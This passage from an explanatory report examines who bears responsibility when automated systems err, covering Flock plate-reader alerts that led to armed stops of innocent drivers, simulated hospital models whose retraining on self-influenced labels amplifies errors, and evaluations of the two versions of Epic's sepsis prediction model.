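The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026) describes a case in which the plate reader worked correctly. Milwaukee police had entered Amber Newell's car in a national crime database for "suspected involvement" in a homicide she had nothing to do with. On 27 July 2026, police stopped her at gunpoint because of a Flock alert while two children were in the car. They kept the car for about a week and a half to examine it and returned it on 6 August, but didn't remove the entry. Minutes after she left the tow lot, another camera read her plate, and police in the suburb of Brookfield stopped her at gunpoint again.

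San Francisco's two checks would not have helped her. The plate matched the alert, and the database still listed the car:

| Why the alert is false | Comparing the plate with the alert | Asking the database about the number | Calling the force that listed the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the plate | Exposes the error | Exposes it only if the officer gives the number actually on the car | Exposes it only if they compare descriptions of the car |
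| Police deleted the entry, but the reader still uses an old copy of the list | No help | Exposes the error | Exposes the error |
| Police never deleted the entry | No help | No help | Exposes the error |

A 2010 model policy from the International Association of Chiefs of Police requires officers to make the comparison by eye before any stop, but it requires the database check, which can catch some outdated entries, only "when circumstances allow".

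Brookfield's officers had reasons to call Milwaukee. The entry described a Buick Enclave, but the plate belonged to a silver Chevrolet Traverse, so the entry may have been wrong from the start. The car had a sticker from Milwaukee's evidence lot, and Newell told an officer that she had just come from there. "We've just gotta go by what it says," another officer said. Newell and her boyfriend sat handcuffed in a patrol car until Milwaukee confirmed that it no longer wanted the vehicle. Even then, the dispatch record read "may be a while till it's cleared from Flock".

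Milwaukee police called the mistake a personnel issue, not a Flock issue, according to *Flock system mix-up leads to guns-drawn Brookfield traffic stop of wrong person* (Quirk, 2026). Newell's lawyer also blames Milwaukee and excuses Brookfield, according to CBS 58's *Driver speaks after she was arrested twice when vehicle was mistakenly flagged*. Newell, however, thinks somebody in Brookfield should have called first.

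Milwaukee bears most of the responsibility, because its staff had the car and could have deleted the entry when they returned the keys. But Brookfield's officers said on camera that outdated entries were "a constant issue". This gave them more reason to check with Milwaukee before drawing their guns, and they could have followed the car while a dispatcher called.

Newell says she lost two jobs because of the stop. Jones reports in *Woman hires attorney after Flock camera database error leads to gunpoint stop* that her lawyer was preparing a claim against Milwaukee. Nobody had filed a lawsuit by 25 August. That day twelve members of Milwaukee's city council asked the police chief to have old alerts removed promptly and to have a person verify an alert before it contributes to a high-risk stop. Verification would have protected Newell only if it included a call to the force that made the entry.

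The Institute for Justice cites three earlier stops, in 2018, 2022 and 2023, after police failed to take a vehicle off a list. Two involved rental cars that police had already recovered. Brian Hofer, whom police held at gunpoint in the 2018 case, argues in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* that manual checks are necessary but not enough, because a plate can match an entry that is itself wrong.

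About a third of the wrongful stops in the institute's review came from machine errors. In the rest, people entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the reader showed. In Roseville, however, most alerts were misreads. The difference may be that officers catch most misreads by looking at the plate but cannot see when an entry is wrong. The institute's cases may also not be typical, because it drew them from news reports and court records.

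### Two errors that produced one match

In a third case, the plate reader and the list were both wrong. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder describes how, in June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, boxed in the Range Rover he was testing for a car website. The carmaker had lost plate 34 03 DTM at a photo shoot in Los Angeles, but the report to police gave it as 34DTM, without the two small digits in the middle. The plate reader also ignored the small digits on Feder's plate, 34 10 DTM, so it found a match.

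The match occurred only because of both errors. The report gave an incomplete number, and the reader recorded "3410DTM" as "34DTM". Police had been following the car's movements for days, so they had time to notice the extra digits, which were clear in Flock's photograph.

After releasing Feder, an officer advised him to drive home and leave the car there, because police in the next town might stop him again. One force's override did not apply to the others, much as a successful appeal on Facebook did not protect other copies of the cartoon. To stop the alerts everywhere, somebody had to correct the original report. Police in Minnesota were tracking four other cars with similar plates that week.

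### What Flock's terms make the customer responsible for

Flock Safety's *Terms and Conditions* (2025) make the customer responsible for "all acts and omissions" of the people who use the service. The clause does not mention alerts, but failing to check a plate is an omission, so between Flock and a police force, the police are responsible for it. Flock also says its alerts are only investigative leads.

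Flock changed its standard terms in August 2026. Haley (2026), Flock's chief legal officer, explains in *Building on Trust* that customers may not use the service to violate another person's legal rights, and that Flock may suspend access when it reasonably suspects that they have. Haley does not mention checking alerts, but an armed stop on an unchecked alert might still fall under the ban, which would give Flock a way to put pressure on careless forces.

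These terms divide responsibility between the company and its customer. Drivers never signed them, so the terms do not settle what the company or its customer owes a driver.

### Whether the vendor shares the blame for a skipped check

The case for blaming the police is that only officers can see the car, and only they decide to draw their guns. The check takes seconds, and Flock has told them that an alert proves nothing. But a vendor that knows how often its alerts are wrong and that officers work in a hurry can predict that some will skip the check.

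Haste explains little in these cases, because Kim had time to check at a red light and the Plymouth officers had days. In September 2026, an officer in Gunnison, Colorado, stopped a mother and two teenagers at gunpoint after following their car through town, according to The Nashville Focal's *Gunnison family demands accountability after Flock camera error* (2026). He could hardly read the plate in a blurry Flock photograph, and dispatchers had told him twice that they had no record of a stolen car. He showed automation bias by acting on the alert despite this evidence.

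The argument against the vendor is stronger if it rests on automation bias instead of haste. Telling officers that alerts are leads does little if their screen shows a car wanted for homicide. The vendor, which designs that screen, could make an officer type in the plate from the photograph before the alert goes out to patrols, or display the date of the list entry. Flock's cameras also record a car's make, model and colour, so its software could warn officers when the list describes a Buick but the camera recorded a Chevrolet, provided that the list includes the make. Extra steps take time, however, and a delay could be serious in an emergency. The head of a national police union told CBS News that readers matter most when there is an immediate threat to life, as in an abduction.

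Only the vendor can fix the model when it confuses letters such as X and Y, though a police force can teach its officers to double-check an X. Flock's terms forbid customers from modifying its software but let Flock update the system as it sees fit and train its algorithms on anonymised customer data.

So when police make an armed stop on a misread, most of the blame belongs to the officers who skipped an easy check and the force that let them. The vendor shares the blame, and more of it if it knew about that kind of misread and did not fix or disclose it. The vendor bears little blame for an entry that police forgot to delete, unless its own copy of the list stays out of date after police have corrected theirs. In practice, cities have paid the settlements. Besides San Francisco's $500,000, Aurora, Colorado, agreed in 2024 to pay $1.9 million to a family whom police had forced to lie on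 hot pavement after mistaking their car's plate for that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

How much a vendor knows about its false alerts depends partly on whether police report them. The Institute for Justice found only one place that regularly published such errors: Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical period, at least a third of the stops prompted by Flock alerts in Oak Park ended with police releasing the driver because of problems with the data. Oak Park ended its contract with Flock in August 2025.

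## Simulated hospital models retrained on their own mistakes

A hospital model's wrong prediction can change the facts it would later be checked against, unlike a wrong alert from a number-plate reader, which doesn't affect whether a car is stolen. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may stop treating the illness and give only palliative care to relieve symptoms. The patient dies, the hospital accurately records the death, and the developer later retrains the model on that record. The model then gives similar patients higher risk scores, and more of them may lose their treatment.

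In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) simulated this cycle, which they call error amplification. They changed labels in old intensive care records and retrained models on the altered data. No doctor acted on these models, so the study shows only what could happen in a hospital.

### How a false alarm becomes a label

In the simulation, a positive label means that the patient died within 48 hours. The recorded label depends on what would have happened with normal treatment and on whether the model raised an alarm:

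| Outcome with normal treatment | Model's prediction | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Death or survival | Death |
| Survival | Survival | Survival |
| Survival | Death (a false alarm) | Death with probability p, otherwise survival |

The probability p is below 1 if doctors ignore some false alarms or if some patients survive when doctors act on them. If doctors act on 60 per cent of false alarms and half of those patients die as a result, p is 0.3. Most simulations used the worst case, p = 1, in which the model decides alone and every false alarm ends in a death.

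Missed deaths do not change the labels here. A patient whom the model wrongly expects to survive gets full treatment and dies anyway, so the recorded label is correct. In other settings, a missed case might be the error that changes the outcome, and missed cases would then affect the labels instead.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. The model predicts 9 per cent for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so doctors withhold ECMO from them. They die, and the retrained model predicts that similar patients have no chance of survival. If ECMO meanwhile improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find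 out.

A trial in "ghost mode" cannot reveal this problem before launch, because hidden predictions change nobody's treatment.

### Why the model seems to improve

Suppose 1,100 patients enter intensive care in a year. With normal treatment 1,000 would survive and 100 would die. The model's false positive rate is 0.1, so it raises 100 false alarms. The expected number of flipped labels is:

p × false positive rate × number of true negatives = p × 0.1 × 1,000

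If p is 1, then 100 labels flip and recorded deaths rise from 100 to 200, or from 9.1 to 18.2 per cent of patients. If p is 0.3, then 30 labels flip and the recorded death rate is 11.8 per cent.

Suppose also that the first model correctly predicts 80 of the 100 unavoidable deaths, and that retraining on the corrupted labels makes it quicker to predict death. The next year brings 1,100 similar patients, and p is still 1:

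| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable deaths it predicts (of 100) | 80 | 85 |
| False alarms (of 1,000) | 100 | 150 |
| Recorded deaths | 200 | 250 |
| Accuracy against what would have happened | 89.1% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy against the hospital's records | 98.2% | 98.6% |

The measured accuracy rises because every false alarm now counts as a correct prediction. The only mistakes left in the records are the deaths that the model missed, and a model that raises more alarms misses fewer of them. A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that retraining had worked.

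A hospital would notice if its death rate doubled, so a loop this strong is unlikely to last, but a weak one is harder to detect. If p were 0.05, the first model would cause five extra deaths among 1,100 patients, which the hospital could easily attribute to a bad winter.

The same team's earlier study, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), suggests that developers compare the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted before launch with the share it predicted afterwards. In the study's example, the share rises from 80 per cent (80 of 100) to 90 per cent (180 of 200). Such a rise is a reason to investigate, though it could also mean that patients' conditions had become easier to predict.

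The AUC may not reveal the problem either. In one of the 2020 simulations, repeated retraining left a simple model's AUC stable while its false positive rate kept rising. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but the corrupted data had moved the threshold, so more survivors scored above it. Van Amsterdam et al. (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, likewise find that a model can score well after deployment and still harm patients. They want hospitals to judge models by their effect on treatment decisions and patients' health.

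### What made the simulated models deteriorate

The intensive care records came from a Boston hospital and covered about 31,000 stays, with 48 facts about each. Adam and colleagues trained their first models on records dated 1996 to 1998. They retrained the models every year and tested each version on the following year's patients, up to 2019. The dates are approximate because the dataset's makers altered them to protect patients' identities. The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they could measure real performance against the originals, which a hospital in this position could not do.

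The choice of threshold made a large difference. Developers often pick the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of deaths that the model predicts. On these data, that threshold had a false positive rate of 19 per cent. A threshold with a false positive rate of 9 per cent started with a lower F1 score but gave a better AUC on average after 2002. For the largest model, it eventually gave a better F1 score too.

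The researchers recommend asking clinicians for the lowest performance they would accept, simulating several updates at each threshold that meets it, and choosing the threshold with the best average result. A developer with too little data for this can instead choose the acceptable threshold with the lowest false positive rate. No single false positive rate is safe in every setting, because the share of labels that false alarms can corrupt depends on how many cases are negative. At a rate of 1 per cent, they can corrupt 0.99 per cent of all labels if 99 per cent of cases are negative, but only 0.01 per cent if 1 per cent are negative.

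The team compared logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, with neural networks of up to four hidden layers, which can fit much more complicated patterns. Model size made no clear difference when the initial false positive rate was 10 per cent, but at 20 per cent the larger networks deteriorated much faster because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. With clean labels and enough data, the largest network had performed better than logistic regression, so a developer who chooses the model with the best score at launch may be choosing the one that will decline fastest. Dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that stop networks from memorising their training data, slowed the decline substantially.

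The update schedule mattered only when the developer threw old data away. Suppose a developer starts with 3,300 clean records and adds 1,100 a year, 100 of them with flipped labels:

| | Wrong labels if the developer keeps all records | Wrong labels if it keeps only the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 100 of 4,400 (2.3%) | 100 of 1,100 (9.1%) |
| After three years | 300 of 6,600 (4.5%) | 100 of 1,100 (9.1%) |

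In the simulations that kept every record, the clean records diluted the wrong labels, and frequent small updates did no more harm than a few large ones. When the developer kept only a moving window of recent records, frequent updates did much more damage, because each new model learned mainly from labels that earlier models had influenced.

In the 2020 study, retraining on only the past year's data was one of the worst methods once false alarms could become labels. Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for dataset shift, and earlier researchers had found that using only the past year's data adapted fastest after the Boston hospital changed its records software in 2008. The 2020 study also compared a model that was never updated with one retrained every year. The retrained model was much better with clean labels, but the model that was never updated was better with the feedback loop.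 A developer therefore needs to know whether predictions are affecting the labels before deciding whether to retrain.

### Why correcting half the errors beat a stricter threshold

Adam and colleagues also compared two ways of halving the number of wrong labels. In one, the model had a false positive rate of 0.2 and p was 0.5, as if people caught half of its false alarms at random. In the other, a stricter threshold cut the false positive rate to 0.1 but p was 1. Among 1,000 survivors, both produce about 100 flipped labels before the first update:

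- 200 false alarms × 0.5 = 100
- 100 false alarms × 1 = 100

Random correction nevertheless led to much less deterioration. The stricter threshold removes only the false alarms with the lowest scores. Every survivor above the new threshold is still recorded as a death, so the training data contain no evidence that such patients can survive. Random correction leaves about half of the survivors correctly labelled at every score, and these labels probably limit the next model's false alarms.

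A doctor who rightly overrides a false alarm therefore protects the patient and also keeps a wrong label out of the next training set. Unlike a release in the warehouse's reject lane, this improves the training data even if nobody records the override.

Real doctors, however, do not correct errors at random. They may catch obvious errors but accept plausible ones, which would leave whole groups of patients with wrong labels, much as under the stricter threshold.

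The 2020 study varied how often doctors followed the model, from half the time to always. False positives rose more slowly when doctors followed it less. In another version, simulated doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate went up, which works only if the error rates they are given are accurate. This helped with one type of model but not with another, whose threshold had shifted in a way that made its error rate on the original data look better.

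### Remedies for corrupted labels

Once the wrong labels are in the data, people can't find them by re-examining cases, as auditors of public test sets did with photographs, because no one can check whether a patient who died would otherwise have lived. Software also has trouble detecting the errors, because they are systematic and agree with the model's own predictions. Adam and colleagues tested methods that search for labels that reduce a model's accuracy, and on a set of credit records, none found the flipped labels better than chance.

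Cruder remedies worked better:

| Remedy | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out every new case that the model predicted positive | Best on the intensive care data | Also discards correct predictions of death |
| Give less weight to records that hurt performance on a small clean set | Second best | Takes a lot of computing, and slows learning when the labels are sound |
| Adjust scores in training for the known false positive rate | Third, and weaker on a set of income records | Needs an accurate false positive rate |
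| Leave out the positive predictions with the lowest scores | Some help in 2022, but worse than random removal in 2020 | Keeps the model's confident mistakes |
| Record the doctor's opinion before showing the prediction | Untested in the simulations | Takes up doctors' time |

Leaving out every predicted positive works because false alarms can occur only among those cases. In the 2020 study, this method came closest to the ideal of removing every wrong label and no others. However, the only new deaths it leaves in the training data are those the model failed to predict, so the model cannot learn anything new about the patients it already rates as most at risk.

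The score adjustment comes from a method for dealing with survey answers that are sometimes false. During training, the software replaces each score with:

false positive rate + (1 − false positive rate) × score

With a false positive rate of 0.2, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.6. A recorded death then raises the model's score less than it otherwise would, which allows for the chance that a false alarm caused it. The researchers recommend this adjustment because it requires few resources and developers can combine it with other remedies.

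Recording the doctor's opinion deals with the cause more directly. For a random sample of patients, the doctor writes down a judgement before seeing the prediction and another immediately afterwards. The developer can then see how much the model changes doctors' judgements, and leave out cases where its predictions seem unreliable. The doctor's first opinion can also be wrong, so it is only evidence about the right label.

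Fresh labels from a source that the model has not influenced also limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied models that learn partly from their own outputs, such as a photo-tagging program whose tags end up in its next training set. They proved that, under certain conditions, the total growth in bias can never exceed:

(m + k) / m × δ

Here m is the number of new human labels in each round, k is the number of labels from the model, and δ is the most bias that one round of training can add. The limit is 2δ if half of the new labels come from people, and 10δ if only a tenth do.

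In a hospital, the outcome of a patient whose doctors never saw the model's prediction plays the role of a human label. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that updating a model safely requires recent data from such patients. To collect it, the hospital would have to withhold the model's output for a group of patients, called a hold-out set. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that this may put patients at risk once the model has become part of normal care. The objection is strong if the model has been shown to help. But if its false alarms are causing deaths, patients in the hold-out set are safer, and the hospital may never learn this without one.

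### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

A correct prediction can also corrupt a label. Suppose a model warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse, nurses give fluids and drugs, and the collapse never happens. The correct warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. Adam and colleagues leave this problem out of their definition of error amplification because it needs different remedies.

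In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse what happens when a developer retrains a model without accounting for how its warnings changed patients' outcomes. Because nurses treated patients with certain warning signs early, the new model learns that such patients usually do well and gives them low scores. Nurses then stop treating them early, more of them collapse, and the next update raises their scores again. Liley and colleagues show mathematically that scores can swing between two values indefinitely. Scores can also settle where the model predicts what happens after nurses respond to its warnings, which is no use to a nurse who wants to know what will happen without treatment. Even a better method of fitting the model can make its actual performance worse.

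A model can appear inaccurate even before it is retrained. Suppose it raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would fall seriously ill without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the illnesses. Only 20 of the patients then fall ill, so in the records only 20 per cent of the alerts appear correct, instead of 60 per cent. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the models whose alerts prompt the most effective treatment may therefore appear the least accurate, and hospitals may abandon them.

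Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented cases back:

true share of correct alerts = recorded share − (model's effect on illness ÷ share of patients with alerts)

The model's effect here is −0.04, or 40 fewer illnesses per 1,000 patients, so the result is 0.20 − (−0.04 ÷ 0.10) = 0.60. The correction worked well in simulations, but a real hospital would first have to estimate how many illnesses the treatment prevents. That estimate relies on an untestable assumption that the records include every factor that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

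Retraining a model on records that its own warnings have changed may make it less accurate, even if few warnings succeed. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, with a threshold set to catch 90 per cent of them. They assumed that 5 per cent of its correct warnings prevented a death. After one round of retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and the false positive rate rose from 56 to 73 per cent. Successful warnings may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also assumed that staff neglected a few patients classified as safe. Marking or removing the patients whose treatment had changed did not fully reverse the rise in false positives.

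Both kinds of corruption can occur on the same ward. If a model's correct warnings save 20 patients in a year and its false alarms lead to 20 other deaths, the hospital's death rate stays the same, but 40 labels differ from what they would have been without the model.

### Retraining without a feedback loop

Updating a model can also cause problems when the labels are correct. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a person would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar in a week. The team divided each of four datasets into six periods and compared four ways of updating the models.

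Models retrained on all past data, or on a random sample of it, had an average AUC of 0.64 to 0.65. Models retrained on only the latest period scored 0.60 to 0.61, about the same as models that were never updated (0.59 to 0.62). Discarding old data was a poor choice here too, although no model had influenced these labels. All the scores are low, so the study is better evidence about the effects of updating than about whether such a model would be useful.

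Up to 7 per cent of predictions flipped between high and low risk from one update to the next. A family could therefore get different advice for the same readings even if average accuracy had not changed. Predictions were unstable for 5.4 per cent of patients from lower-income households and 3.6 per cent of those from higher-income ones, and for 4.2 per cent of older patients and 1.3 per cent of younger ones. These gaps are based on few patients. Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that retraining on the latest period consistently widened differences between groups. Their averages are less clear, since the gap between the sexes in how many high-risk weeks the model caught was smaller with this method (0.13) than with full retraining (0.16).

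Adding a new type of data can shift alerts from one group of patients to another. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied models that gained access to laboratory results. In one experiment, the system raised alerts for the 20 per cent of patients with the highest scores. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the share flagged was 72 to 80 per cent lower in all five racial groups than with a model retrained without the new data. For those covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, the share fell from 6.3 to 0.7 per cent.

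Keeping the old scores for patients without tests did not close the gap, because patients with tests moved above them on the alert list. The gap closed only when the researchers changed the list. A developer could therefore supply a more accurate model that leaves some patients worse off, and the hospital might have to change how it allocates alerts to correct the harm.

### Two explanations for the same record

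After a feedback loop has started, the hospital's records no longer show who made a mistake:

| What the records contain | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of death, patient died | The patient would have died anyway | The prediction led doctors to withdraw treatment that would have worked |
| Prediction of death, patient survived | The warning led to treatment that saved the patient | The patient was never in danger |

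The developer can cite the first row as proof that its model works, and the hospital can cite the second as proof that it doesn't, but both could be mistaken. In an ordinary labelling error, someone recorded the wrong answer, and checking again can show who. Here the hospital accurately recorded what happened, and the label is wrong only as a record of what would have happened without the prediction.

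Responsibility is also spread over time. Suppose that in its second year, the retrained model raises a false alarm about a patient, and the patient dies. The developer chose to retrain on records that the first model had influenced, but those records reflect decisions that other doctors made about other patients a year earlier. If those doctors had ignored more of the first model's false alarms, the second model might have been right.

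One model can also corrupt the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first used a model to prevent kidney injury and later trained a second model to predict death. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings prevented kidney injury, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the second model's false positive rate rose from 37 to 46 per cent. If different firms had built the two models, the second firm would be blamed for an increase in errors that occurred because the first model worked.

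Better records would narrow the dispute. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to promptly start tracking the patients whom predictions affect. The hospital would need to save each prediction, whether the doctor saw it, what the doctor thought beforehand and which treatment followed. Only the hospital can collect most of this, and usually only the developer can use it to clean the training data. If the hospital supplied such records and the developer retrained without using them, the developer would bear most of the responsibility for the amplified errors. If the hospital kept no such records, it would share the blame, though a developer that retrained without asking for them should have expected the errors.

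Even then, a hospital that compared patients with a hold-out set might establish that false alarms had caused about 30 deaths in a year, but it could not tell the families which patients would otherwise have lived.

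## The Epic sepsis model and who should keep it up to date

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic sepsis model on real patients, whereas no doctor acted on the simulated models. In sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are also common in other illnesses.

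Epic Systems sells the software in which many hospitals keep their patient records, and its sepsis model runs inside that software. Epic released version 1 of the model in 2018 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). It had built the model using data from more than 400,000 hospital visits in three health systems between 2013 and 2015 (Healthcare Innovation, *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model multiplies facts about a patient, such as vital signs and laboratory results, by fixed weights called coefficients, then adds the products. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Hospitals could not change the coefficients, which stayed the same even when a hospital's mix of patients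 changed.

### Why Michigan switched off the alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts because nurses reported getting too many. According to an interview in MedCity News (2021), repeated alerts had caused nurses "a lot of moral distress" because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

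The pandemic had caused a large dataset shift. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes three common causes of such shifts. The technology can change, as when a hospital's new records software stores the same facts in a different format. The population can change, as when richer people move into a poor district and bring different illnesses. People's behaviour can also change, as when a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more patients to get tested for a rare condition. In spring 2020 the patient population changed within weeks because hospitals cancelled planned operations and filled beds with people who had a new disease.

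Some definitions of dataset shift, including one that Hatherley quotes, also require the system to perform worse as a result. A hospital cannot tell from the number of alerts alone whether that has happened. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, at a threshold of 6 and with at most one alert per patient per day:

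| | Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The model may have been no less accurate than before, even though alerts rose by 43 per cent while the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. If the 3,525 missing patients were all people coming in for planned operations who would never have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with an alert from 9 to 14 per cent (953 of 6,634). The other 410 alerts a day need a different explanation, possibly that the remaining patients were sicker. More than a quarter of people in hospital with Covid-19 during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

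Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so nobody knows how many of the extra alerts were right. Even correct alerts can do harm when nurses have no time to answer them. Many hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that response might not suit a patient with a virus.

The pause was therefore reasonable even without proof that the model had got worse. It was crude, because it stopped correct alerts along with false ones, but the hospital could do it at once, without new data or help from Epic, and could reverse it just as quickly. A hospital that pauses alerts can also keep calculating the scores in the background and compare them with patients' outcomes to see whether it should switch the alerts back on. Wong and colleagues consider health systems that use the alerts responsible for being able to assess and disable them quickly.

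### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

In June 2021, researchers at the same university published a test of version 1 on patients from before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic had told its customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in about 180 stays, including about 22 with sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases. If the model did no better during the pandemic, the hospital lost few useful warnings by pausing it.

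Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that organisations must do before using the model, according to Tech Brew's *Study* (2021). Epic thus attributed the error to the deployer, but its objection does little to explain the low AUC. A hospital could move version 1's threshold or work out what each score meant for its own patients, but neither step changes how the model ranks patients, so neither changes the AUC. Tuning could have raised the AUC only by uncovering a fault in the data that the hospital fed to the model.

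Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* also reports Epic's other objection, that the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that this was the real disagreement and accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the government agencies that judge hospitals on sepsis, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

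The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12.15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2 pm. A test that counts the 12.15 score credits the model with a warning of nearly two hours, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. In a later Michigan study, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers used only scores from before treatment began. They suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' suspicions, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

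Michigan's results were not unusual. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of version 1 and found an average AUC of 0.65. One of these studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common and highest in the two where it was rarest. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures where in that range its own AUC would fall.

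Some evidence favours version 1. One hospital study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44 per cent after alerts based on the model began. But the study compared patients before and after the alerts began, and identified them by billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if treatment had not improved.

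### How a hospital trains version 2

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the critical study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) dates the release to November 2022. Version 2 builds many small decision trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. It also uses a newer definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3. Epic began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it on patients, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

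Dutta and colleagues describe how this worked at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Epic had fixed the type of model, its inputs and the training settings. The hospitals' staff linked each input to the matching item in their own records, so that the model would receive a blood test result, for example, even if their laboratory used a different name for it. They then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from January to May 2023. A program labelled each visit by checking the records for signs of organ failure and for orders of antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for infection).

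The hospitals next ran the model in "ghost mode" from March to August 2024, with its scores hidden from clinicians. This protected the labels, because Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom a doctor ordered antibiotics and a culture. A visible alert might prompt those orders and so help produce the label used to judge the alert correct. A hospital that later retrains the model on such records also risks amplifying the model's errors.

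### Three evaluations from 2026

Version 2 has a general form, which Epic trained, and local forms adapted to particular hospitals. Published accounts do not always distinguish them clearly. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) identify only the Mass General Brigham study as having tested a local version. But Wong and colleagues state that all four health systems in their 2026 study had also adjusted the model to their own patients.

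| Study | Form of version 2 | Visits | AUC | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | Adjusted separately in four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Trained locally at Mass General Brigham | 198,494 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | General form, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals | 31,951 | 0.86 | 14.5% |

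The last column compares thresholds at which the model caught about 60 per cent of sepsis cases. The general form's AUC falls within the range of the adjusted forms' AUCs, so these figures are not evidence that local training helps. Local training may well help, but none of the three studies ran both forms on the same patients.

Wong and colleagues compared the two versions of the Epic sepsis model on the same patients, using version 2 for alerts while version 1 ran in the background. Version 2 did better in every health system. Version 1's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Version 2 also depended much less on clinicians' suspicions. Doctors often order antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, and version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first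 of these orders.

The results varied widely between the four health systems:

| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

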